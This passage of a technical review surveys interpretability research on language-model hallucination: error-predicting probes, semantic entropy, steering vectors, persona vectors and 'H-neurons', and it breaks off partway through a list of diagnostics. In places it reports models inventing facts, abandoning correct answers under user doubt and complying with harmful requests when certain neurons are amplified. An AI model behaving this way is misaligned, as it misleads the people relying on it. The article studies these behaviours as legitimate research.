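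The division does help with detection. In the three models for which Luo and colleagues give details, a separate probe predicted which group a case belongs to with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93. They used its predictions to weight two specialised probes. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, a single probe scored 0.70, a pair of ordinary probes 0.71 and the specialised pair 0.75.

When the model is given its answer again without the question, its activations can't contain any trace of how uncertain it was when it wrote that answer. So if the answer-anchored signal is real, a probe that still makes the same prediction must be using some property of the text, such as its wording or how common the named place is. That may be enough to flag many confabulations, which involve the most obscure names, but it doesn't explain why the model produced them.

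All three experiments also keep the answer the same and test what influences the probe, so they can't show whether either signal influences what the model writes.

### Predicting an error before the answer

A probe that reads the last token of the prompt avoids the problem of timing. One current detector of this kind is HalluTracer, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, tested on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, it trains a probe on the output of every attention head and keeps the head that does best on the training data. This gives one score per layer, L₁ to Lₘ, and the detector's output is their average:

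L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

Averaging across layers beat the best single layer in all 18 comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.2 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Learning a separate weight for each layer added almost no further improvement, apparently because the layers carry largely the same information. Probing the residual stream instead of the attention heads gave similar or better results.

Of the methods compared, HalluTracer had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. However, three of the four benchmarks use prompts that ask whether a given statement is true. Only TruthfulQA tests whether the detector can predict errors in an answer the model is about to write.

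| Benchmark | What the detector predicts | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| TrueFalse (Azaria and Mitchell's statements) | Truth of a given statement | 0.95–0.99 |
| HELM | Truth of a given statement | 0.88–0.90 |
| HaluEval2 | Truth of a given statement | 0.81–0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | Errors in the model's own answer | 0.71–0.81 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the score falls from 0.97 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements to 0.71 on the model's own answers. The two tests use different materials, so the size of the drop isn't a clean measurement, but success on the first clearly doesn't guarantee success on the second. TruthfulQA's questions also tend to elicit common misconceptions rather than inventions. A detector could do fairly well on them by recognising questions that contain a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues suspected their own probe did on the same dataset.

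### Same distance, different angle

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) studied how the residual stream changes when a right or wrong answer enters the text. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. One was whether a retired 68-year-old client should buy high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. The model processed each question alone, with the correct answer added, and with the incorrect answer added.

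If h is the activation for the question alone and h⁺ and h⁻ are those with the right and wrong answers, the two changes are

d⁺ = h⁺ − h and d⁻ = h⁻ − h

In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average lengths of d⁺ and d⁻ differed by at most 5.5% at every depth measured. The cosine between them fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers, which corresponds to angles of about 37 to 49 degrees. When both changes have length r and the angle between them is θ, the squared distance between the two activations is 2r²(1 − cos θ), so all the separation comes from the angle, and a detector that measured only the size of the change would miss it.

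This fits the idea that correctness has a direction, but two different words would probably move the activation in different directions even if both were correct. Marín acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control with an unrelated token. After a wrong answer, late-layer activations favoured the wrong token over the right one by up to 11.5 to 1. The model may be registering an error, as the paper's title suggests, or just adapting to the token it was given.

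Marín also copied the activation from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time. In the two models where this test worked properly, no band of layers consistently restored the right token. The study therefore doesn't identify a place where the model rejects wrong answers. It also doesn't test the models' own answers.

### Uncertainty

A model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer every time, while a model that is guessing tends to vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation. Researchers sample several answers, typically ten, group those with the same meaning, and compute

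H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers name the same birthplace, H is 0. If five name one town, three another and two a third, H is 1.03.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict from a single activation whether semantic entropy would be high or low. AUROCs were mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, and the probes worked nearly as well on activations from before the model started its answer. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had included no such passages.

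Kossen and colleagues used these probes to predict errors. The probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness when tested on datasets seen in training, and better on datasets left out of training. Their advantage in AUROC on the left-out datasets was 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers, and 0.02 and 0.06 in the two models tested on longer answers. Correctness was also harder to predict than semantic entropy. These results make sense if the activations represent the model's uncertainty, and correctness probes partly detect that uncertainty along with quirks of their training data.

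Orgad and colleagues' results on types of error support the same conclusion. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to detect different patterns in the answers. The probes were best at detecting scattered guessing, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

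A model that invents a birthplace for Wilson Brown will probably name different towns on different attempts, so an uncertainty probe might catch many confabulations even if it doesn't represent that the answers are false.

Uncertainty doesn't account for all errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a child requesting help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In between 10% and 40% of these errors, the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated confident from uncertain answers.

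For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, these confident errors overlapped by 27% between two different settings, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they weren't just noise. The model had repeatedly given the right answer before, so they aren't confabulations in the sense of inventions about unknown things. But they show that "hallucination" covers errors that one uncertainty direction can't explain.

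*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* similarly distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Those that build on what the model has learned about a subject produce activations much like those of correct answers, and standard detectors miss them. Hallucinations that don't build on such knowledge are easier to detect, and their activations form separate clusters. Confabulations about people unknown to the model should mostly be of the second kind.

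### Difficulty and familiarity

A probe can also score well by recognising hard questions. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with 80% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy has an AUROC of

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

That is higher than Orgad and colleagues' probes scored on trivia when applied at the end of the question. But this probe uses no information about any particular answer, so it would score 0.5 within either group.

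Three recent papers compare probes with simple baselines of this kind:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness from features of the prompt, including its category, which largely determines its difficulty. Adding the activations raises accuracy by about 3 percentage points at most, which is within the noise. On questions about obscure subjects, the probe does 2.5 points worse than the baseline.
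- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) starts from information in the output. Activations improve the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database. On that task, the identity of the identifier alone already gives an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.
- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that activations early in the model's reasoning add little once the baseline includes question difficulty. But they still help to distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

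The last result is the most favourable to the probes because it compares two answers to the same question, which share its difficulty and subject. Many other studies report a single AUROC over all questions, so it's unclear how well their probes would distinguish between answers to the same question.

A familiarity signal would still help explain confabulation, since the definition depends on whether the model has knowledge of the subject, but it would be a different explanation from a truth direction. Probes can also rely on much cruder shortcuts. On Kossen and colleagues' biology dataset, probes on Llama 2 7B did very well even in early layers, probably because they could recognise yes-or-no questions, whose answers vary little.

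### Did the model know?

A successful probe does not show that the model knew its answer was wrong. That knowledge comes partly from the probe's training labels, and the model may never use the information that the probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann raise this second objection against statement probes, and it applies here too.

Kevin Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this inference in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using cases where a probe and the model's output disagree. They found that probes were often more accurate because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more confident, correct answers. A probe can raise average accuracy by assigning a probability near 50% where the model was confidently wrong, without identifying the correct answer.

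Orgad and colleagues have better evidence that models sometimes encode a right answer they don't give. They used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, such as those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one. The difficulty of the question can't explain the probe's choices, since all the candidates answer the same question. The probe may still be picking answers with the typical wording of correct ones, but the activations clearly contain useful information that the usual way of choosing an answer doesn't use.

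A probe's success depends on how well it suits the task. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) derived a direction from multiple-choice science questions and used it to choose among five freely written answers to each trivia question. Its choices were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever one was available. They attribute this result to the difference in format between multiple-choice and freely written answers.

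Even the better result doesn't carry over to confabulation. No sample can contain Wilson Brown's real birthplace, so there is no right answer for the activations to favour. At most, a model could represent that it lacks the information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that the choice between refusing and confabulating must appear in the late activations, because those activations produce it. This is true, but it makes a probe's success there unsurprising, because the probe may detect only the first word of the refusal that the model is about to write.

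## Adding a hallucination direction to change what the model says

A probe that predicts errors shows only that a direction correlates with them. Steering along that direction tests whether it can also change what the model writes.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for truthfulness, using TruthfulQA. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B and chose the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. For each chosen head, they computed the difference between its average output for true answers and for false ones. As the model generated text, they shifted the head's output along that difference at every token, by 15 standard deviations in their preferred setting. This amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer to the residual stream. On Alpaca, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of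 informative ones rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA 7B, a similar shift raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while shifts in random directions raised it only to 31.2%, so the choice of direction mattered. Larger shifts also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful.

Later studies have moved from TruthfulQA's misconceptions to material that is closer to confabulation.

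### Real and invented names

Ardoin and colleagues wrote 1,510 questions in eight categories, about half of them on real things and half on invented ones, such as the English word "Brindish". They checked that the invented names had no significant search engine results. They then recorded the residual stream of Llama 3 8B's chat version at the last token of each question, before the model starts its answer. They used layer 14, where the two groups were easy to separate.

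They computed the direction in three steps:

1. Apply sparse principal component analysis to all the activations. This finds axes along which the activations vary a lot, with each axis using only some of the 4,096 entries.
2. Describe each activation by its position along these axes, and average the positions for real and for invented names.
3. Convert the two averages back into full activations and subtract one from the other.

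The first step doesn't use the labels, so the axes it finds may have little to do with whether a name is real. Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on two of these axes for one category and tested it on the other seven. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training category | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 95.8 | 92 | 95 |
| Art and culture | 94.6 | 92 | 94 |
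| Proteins | 93.9 | 91 | 89 |
| Law | 90 | 91 | 94 |
| English words | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| French words | 83.6 | 83 | 88 |
| Airports | 74.3 | 68 | 57 |
| Medicine | 51.2 | 92 | 94 |

Training on medical questions fails completely in Llama but works well in both Qwen models. A classifier trained on the other categories gets 92.5% of the medical questions right in Llama, so the medical activations do contain the signal, and the projection probably missed it. Ardoin and colleagues' results for Falcon-Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, support this explanation. Training on medical questions gave 53% accuracy on the other categories with the projection and 89% without it.

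As a control, Ardoin and colleagues trained classifiers on questions that need no knowledge of the person named. A classifier trained on "What is the last letter of {name}?" scored 50.3% on the other categories, and one trained on rhymes scored 47.8%. Classifiers trained on three questions about the same people that do need knowledge scored 90 to 94%. They conclude that the direction captures how the model responds to a request for facts, not just whether it knows the name. The control supports this, although a classifier trained on requests to write the name backwards still scored 71.2%.

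But the labels only show whether the name is real. Llama sometimes replied that an invented film or book didn't exist, and these replies have the same label as made-up answers. So the direction could represent that the requested fact is missing, rather than that the model is about to invent it. Comparing the two kinds of reply to invented names would help distinguish these possibilities.

Ardoin and colleagues added multiples of the celebrity direction at layer 14 and tested it on the other categories. Pushing towards the real-name side reduced confabulation. When they asked about the made-up disorder again, the model replied that the disorder seemed to be fictional. Moderate pushes did not change most answers about real things, and only very strong pushes made the model deny knowing about them. Pushing the other way increased confabulation up to a point, but stronger pushes then reduced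 it, perhaps because the text was becoming incoherent.

The mild effect on real names doesn't establish that the direction is specific to confabulation, because a general push towards declining to answer could have the same effect. Suppose the model declines whenever some internal total is below 0, and the total is usually 10 for a real name and 3 for an invented one. A push of −4 changes these to 6 and −1, so the model declines only for the invented name. A push of −12 changes them to −2 and −9, so it declines for both.

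Another copy of Llama 3 graded the answers and agreed with human labels 95% of the time. It was instructed to give a 1 if the text contained some information on the topic, and a 0 if it contained none or stated that the thing didn't exist. If the same instructions applied to real names, a wrong answer counted as much as a right one. Without any steering, Llama stated that Hangzhou's airport serves over 1.5 million passengers a day, several times the traffic of the world's busiest airport, and this answer would have received a 1. The result therefore shows that the model kept answering questions about real things, but doesn't show whether its answers stayed correct.

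### Summaries and their sources

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) studied a different property, whether a document supports a text. A separate observer model reads the document followed by a possible continuation. A linear probe on the observer's residual stream at the final full stop predicts whether the last sentence is unsupported. The probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text.

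For two collections of news articles, they had a GPT model replace a sentence in each summary with one that either kept to the article or added a made-up detail. They also built ContraTales, 2,000 short stories, each with one ending that fits the first sentence and one that contradicts it. In one story, a man who has been bald for ten years goes to the barber for either scalp oil or a haircut.

With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe's F1 score was 0.99 and 0.97 on the two news collections and 0.75 on ContraTales. With the larger Gemma 2 27B, it was 0.84 on ContraTales. If half the endings are contradictory, a detector that flags every ending has an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. A probe trained on one news collection also did well on the other. But a GPT model wrote the made-up sentences in both collections from similar prompts, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such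 sentences may have recognisable quirks.

To find where the signal comes from, they calculated a = g · u for each block, where u is the block's output and g is the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the residual stream. This product estimates how much the block raises or lowers the score. For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score, layer 8 the most, and the one in layer 9 lowered it strongly. Other feed-forward blocks contributed little, and no attention heads stood out consistently.

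This pattern held on all three datasets, but O'Neill and colleagues averaged only the 100 highest-scoring examples in each. The three blocks might contribute similarly when the sentence is supported, in which case they wouldn't explain the difference between supported and unsupported sentences. Comparing the highest-scoring examples with the lowest-scoring ones would settle this, and switching off the blocks would directly test the estimates of their contributions.

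### Unsupported text or new text

O'Neill and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma 2 2B by training a probe on layer 10 and adding its direction there once, as the model began to summarise a news article. They produced 128 summaries at each steering strength. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained unsupported information, and a text-matching program looked for repeated phrases. At a strength of +60, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and fewer than 5% contained repetition. At −60, 35% contained hallucinations and 84% contained repetition.

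At −60, 65% of the summaries were free of hallucinations, but at most 16% were free of repetition. At least 49% were therefore repetitive but free of hallucinations. These made up at least three-quarters of the summaries the judge accepted, so this is hardly a useful way to make summaries more faithful.

The probe's readings on unrelated text suggest why this happened. O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe for Gemma 2 9B on a million passages from a large text collection. They found no pattern in the passages with the highest readings, but those with the lowest consistently contained repetition. One of these contained the same question about healing spells in a video game twice, word for word.

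The direction may therefore separate new text from repeated text. In the news data, hallucinated text is usually also new text, since made-up details bring in new words while faithful sentences reuse the article's. If the direction does separate new from repeated text, subtracting it reduces hallucination only because the model repeats earlier text and so adds few new claims.

ContraTales offers some evidence against this, because both endings of each story are new and a measure of word overlap scored only 0.66. But O'Neill and colleagues trained a separate probe on those stories, and its direction may differ from the one for news. They also raised the F1 score on ContraTales from 0.75 to 0.89 by first training the observer on 1,000 correct endings. That training might have made the observer better at recognizing what follows from a story, or just made correct endings more familiar.

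An experiment that varies support and novelty separately could decide the matter. Suppose an article states that Acme bought Borel. The two interpretations predict different readings for two of the following sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Reading if the direction tracks support | Reading if it tracks novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Acme bought Borel (copied) | Low | Low |
| Borel now belongs to Acme (reworded) | Low | High |
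| Borel bought Acme (same words, false) | High | Low |
| Acme's chairman resigned (invented) | High | High |

To improve the steering test, researchers could use the same sentences to compute a novelty direction, subtracting the average activation for copied sentences from the average for reworded ones. They could then remove that component from the hallucination direction and steer with the rest. If unsupported claims became rarer without more repetition, the remaining direction would affect whether claims are supported. This result would not show whether it also affects inventions about unknown people, since O'Neill and colleagues tested only claims that can be checked against a given text.

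### A vector for a hallucinating character

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as a character trait, alongside others such as "evil" and sycophancy. To extract a trait's vector, researchers give a model two sets of prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. A second model filters out answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. They then average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, average again over the answers in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

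This vector comes from answers the model gave when told to make things up, so it may represent following that instruction or playing an unreliable character, as well as whatever happens when the model confabulates unprompted.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested the method on two chat models. The judge scored hallucination from 0 to 100. They added the vector at the strength that raised this score most while keeping the text reasonably coherent. They then subtracted the vector on prompts designed to bring out hallucination. The arrows run from the score without steering to the score with it.

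| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding the vector** | | |
| Hallucination score | 17 → 62 | 11 → 89 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3% → 67.4% | 71.8% → 71.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.1% → 73.1% | 78.5% → 71.6% |
| **Subtracting the vector** | | |
| Hallucination score | 98 → 79 | 80 → 39 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3% → 67.2% | 71.8% → 71.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.1% → 77.3% | 78.5% → 74.3% |

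In Llama, the vector is much better at producing hallucinations than at preventing them, though a strength chosen for subtraction might prevent more. The side effects on general knowledge are small, but Qwen's mathematics score falls by 4 to 7 percentage points. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, also found that hallucination was easy to increase. It was among the five most steerable of 53 traits in Qwen3 8B, along with exaggeration and rudeness. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their vectors with random ones or with vectors from shuffled labels.

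Perin and colleagues' own method makes the change permanent by editing the output weights of attention blocks so that a typical input adds the vector to the residual stream. Subtracting the hallucination vector cut Llama's hallucination score from 98 to 2, but it also cut the score for "evil" from 95 to 26 and the score for sycophancy from 92 to 51. In Qwen, the hallucination edit suppressed "evil" slightly better than the edit meant to suppress it.

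The prompts in these tests push the model towards each trait, so the edit may partly work by making the model less likely to play a bad character. On TruthfulQA, the edit that nearly eliminated hallucination on the judge's scale raised Llama's accuracy at picking the true answer only from 37.6% to 39.2%. This suggests that much of that drop in hallucination is specific to the prompts, although TruthfulQA isn't a test of confabulation either.

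### What a successful push can establish

Each of these experiments shows that shifting activations along some vector is enough to alter a model's behaviour under the conditions tested. By contrast, steering along Ying and colleagues' truth directions hardly changed which answers a model preferred, even though the directions were easy to read. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work better where the two classes are further apart, but it doesn't establish that the separation causes the improvement.

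Steering doesn't identify a unique vector, however. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small push αv, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

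so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first of two entries, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer the model equally well, although their cosine is only about 0.2.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, and found little difference in the output. But the added vectors had a length of 1, which may be tiny compared with the activations. They also found pairs of vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions but had similar effects, which could mean that neither vector had much effect.

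The size of the added vector is a more serious problem. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They compared each vector with the natural change in the model's activations when the prompt contains correct examples of the task instead of scrambled ones. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. These vectors produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every later layer. When the researchers shortened the vectors to the natural size, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

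They also tested other directions at the full length. In Llama, none worked nearly as well as the intended vector. In Qwen, three directions taken from related data or from another task worked slightly better than the intended vector, while a random direction had about a third of the intended vector's effect. Comparing a vector only with a random direction can therefore be too weak a test. These experiments cover one task in each model, and neither task involves hallucination, but hallucination vectors need the same checks. For example, Li and colleagues use a shift of 15 standard deviations, which is far larger than the usual variation along their directions.

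*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely doesn't match that of any real prompt. Possible prompts form a countable set, like the whole numbers, so even a tiny change to an activation will almost always produce one that no prompt does. For interpreting an experiment, the lack of an exact match matters less than how far steering moves the activation from the ones the model normally produces.

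An average effect can also hide opposite effects on individual prompts. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), vectors computed from a difference of means shift behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Part of the cause is a component that makes up only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering along that component alone reversed the intended effect in 53 to 100% of cases. Steering could therefore lower the average rate of confabulation while making the model confabulate on some questions.

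A model can get a low hallucination score by refusing every question or by copying its source, since copying rarely adds anything unsupported. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), the judge labels refusals separately instead of giving them a low hallucination score. This helps if the researchers also report how often the model refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Refusing is the right response to a question about a name the model has no information on, so a useful vector should increase refusals only for such names.

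A vector may also represent several properties. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that their direction could combine the unfamiliarity of a topic with a tendency to be creative, and Perin and colleagues' results show that the effects of a hallucination vector can spread widely. Sparse autoencoder features may be narrower, but intervening on one raises the same questions about the size of the intervention and its side effects.

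Shih and colleagues provide an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model on a puzzle in which each move changes a state, and had it write down the state after every move. They altered the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next step followed from the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had altered something the model went on to use rather than just making one answer more likely.

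A similar test for confabulation would make the model treat Wilson Brown as unknown and then ask different questions about him. If the edit works as intended, the model should decline to give his birthplace. It should still be able to answer that LeBron James is more famous than Wilson Brown, and that the last letter of "Wilson Brown" is "n". A vector that only makes refusals more likely would tend to make the model refuse all three questions.

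## Small sets of neurons linked to hallucination

A steering vector shifts the whole residual stream, regardless of which parts of the model normally produce the behaviour. Some researchers have looked for those parts among individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks, where O'Neill and colleagues had also traced much of the signal behind their probe for unsupported text. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so one that caused confabulation would give researchers both a direction and a place to intervene. Setting its activation to zero would remove only that neuron's contribution.

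Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict whether a model's answer is wrong, a claim that later papers have tested. They argue that these neurons, which they call H-neurons, make a model too willing to go along with its user.

### Selecting neurons with a sparse probe

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contain the answer itself.

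For each neuron, they measured how large its contribution is compared with the output of its whole block. If zⱼ is the activation of neuron j at some token, wⱼ its fixed output vector and m the block's output, the contribution score is

cⱼ = |zⱼwⱼ| / |m|

where the bars stand for length. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 has a score of 0.02. Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens in the response.

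The score discards the activation's sign, although activations of 2 and −2 push the stream in opposite directions. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose negative activations promote the word "John" when the answer is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the John of the Gospels.

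A linear probe then predicts from all the scores whether the model is stating a wrong answer. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j. The second term, called an L1 penalty, drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The positive examples are the answer tokens of wrong answers. The negative examples are the answer tokens of right answers and the remaining tokens of both, so a neuron that is active whenever the model writes anything is of little use to the probe. The neurons that end up with positive weights are the H-neurons.

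Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia with the H-neurons silenced. This favours neurons that can be silenced without making the model's answers less accurate.

Their training questions also come from the two extremes of difficulty. Questions that a model always gets right tend to be about famous things, so the neurons may respond to unfamiliar subjects rather than false answers, like the features for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found.

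### Detection in six models

The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, followed in brackets by the accuracy of probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions. The last column uses questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | H-neurons per million | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented things |
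|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
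| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On questions about real things, probes on the H-neurons outperformed probes on random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in every model, even though they were trained only on TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B has only about nine H-neurons, but they still carry some information about errors on biomedical questions.

The last column is the closest to confabulation, and its results vary the most. Four models reach 87 to 97%, but in Llama 3.1 8B the H-neurons score 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons. The probe's threshold came from trivia questions, so it may be wrong for invented names. An AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether the neurons are uninformative for those names.

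A probe could also do well in this column by telling refusals from answers, since questions about invented things have no correct answer and the accurate responses are presumably refusals. In Mistral 7B, the difference between the two kinds of response is spread widely over the neurons. About 160 random neurons already reach 80.9%, and the H-neurons add 10 points to that.

### A tendency to comply

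To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They measured the effect on four kinds of compliance:

- whether the model accepts a question's false premise, for instance that cats have feathers
- whether it adopts false claims from a text in the prompt, for instance about Marie Curie
- whether it gives up a right answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
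- whether it complies with harmful requests that it should refuse

All four generally rose with α. The average increase per unit of α was about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so tripling the neurons' activations rather than silencing them added roughly 7 to 9 points. The rise wasn't always steady. For example, as α grew, Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubtful users more often at first and then less often.

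Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be false or unsafe. On this view, a model invents a birthplace because the user expects one. The idea is attractive because it would explain why a model answers instead of declining. Probes that compare only right and wrong answers can't explain this.

The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence for detection. Gao and colleagues compared against random neurons when they tested detection, but not when they scaled activations. Tripling the activations of any set of neurons might damage a model slightly, and that damage might make it overlook more false premises. The test with false texts is also ambiguous, because a summariser should follow the given text even when it contradicts the model's stored facts. If hallucination means making claims that the given document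 doesn't support, raising α made the model hallucinate less on this test. None of the four tests measures how often the model invents answers about unknown people, though the false-premise test comes close.

### An origin in pretraining

Gao and colleagues also applied each probe, without retraining, to the base version of its chat model. The AUROCs were above chance for all six models on three sets of questions, and above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. The team then ranked all the neurons by how much chat training had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. The H-neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, compared with an expected 0.5 for random neurons.

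The predictive signal therefore seems to exist before chat training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining already produces errors. But Gao and colleagues compared these AUROCs with guessing, not with random neurons, which did better than guessing in the chat models. The result is also slightly hard to reconcile with over-compliance, because base models are not trained to satisfy users. A signal they share with chat models may be better described as unfamiliarity or uncertainty.

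### Why a sparse probe's choice is partly arbitrary

Many neurons have similar activations, and an L1 penalty handles such neurons badly. Suppose that neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and that each has a correlation of about 0.5 with errors. Scale both activations and the error label y to have mean 0 and variance 1. With squared error in place of the logistic loss, to keep the arithmetic short, the sparse probe minimises

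½ × average of (y − w₁A − w₂B)² + 0.4(|w₁| + |w₂|)

A dense probe has the penalty 0.2(w₁² + w₂²) instead. The two probes choose these weights in two samples of questions that differ only slightly:

| | Correlation with errors (A, B) | Sparse probe (w₁, w₂) | Dense probe (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.50, 0.51 | 0, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Second sample | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.11, 0 | 0.23, 0.20 |

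The sparse probe selects only B in the first sample and only A in the second. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise, determines which neuron it selects. Once one neuron is in the probe, the other adds too little new information to offset its penalty. The dense probe avoids this by dividing the weight between the neurons, because squaring penalizes one large weight more than two small ones.

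Both versions of the sparse probe predict errors equally well, so a researcher can't tell from their accuracy that the choice between A and B was arbitrary. But the choice matters a great deal for intervention. If only A affects what the model writes, a researcher with the first sample will silence B, see no change, and may wrongly conclude that no single neuron matters.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether H-neurons have this problem. They used Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, and selected neurons with almost the same method. Detection held up well on trivia and biomedical questions, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.97 in Gemma, though it was only 0.63 on Natural Questions. They then applied five diagnostics, mostly to Gemma:

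1. They looked for close substitutes. Of the 22 H-neurons they had selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the probe had left out.
2. They repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training data. To compare two selections, they divided the number of neurons in both by the number in either, so two sets of ten that share six score 6/14, or 0.43. The averages were 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for Natural Questions.
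3. They trained a dense probe and took its most heavily weighted neurons. Between 0 and 25% of the H-neurons were among them.
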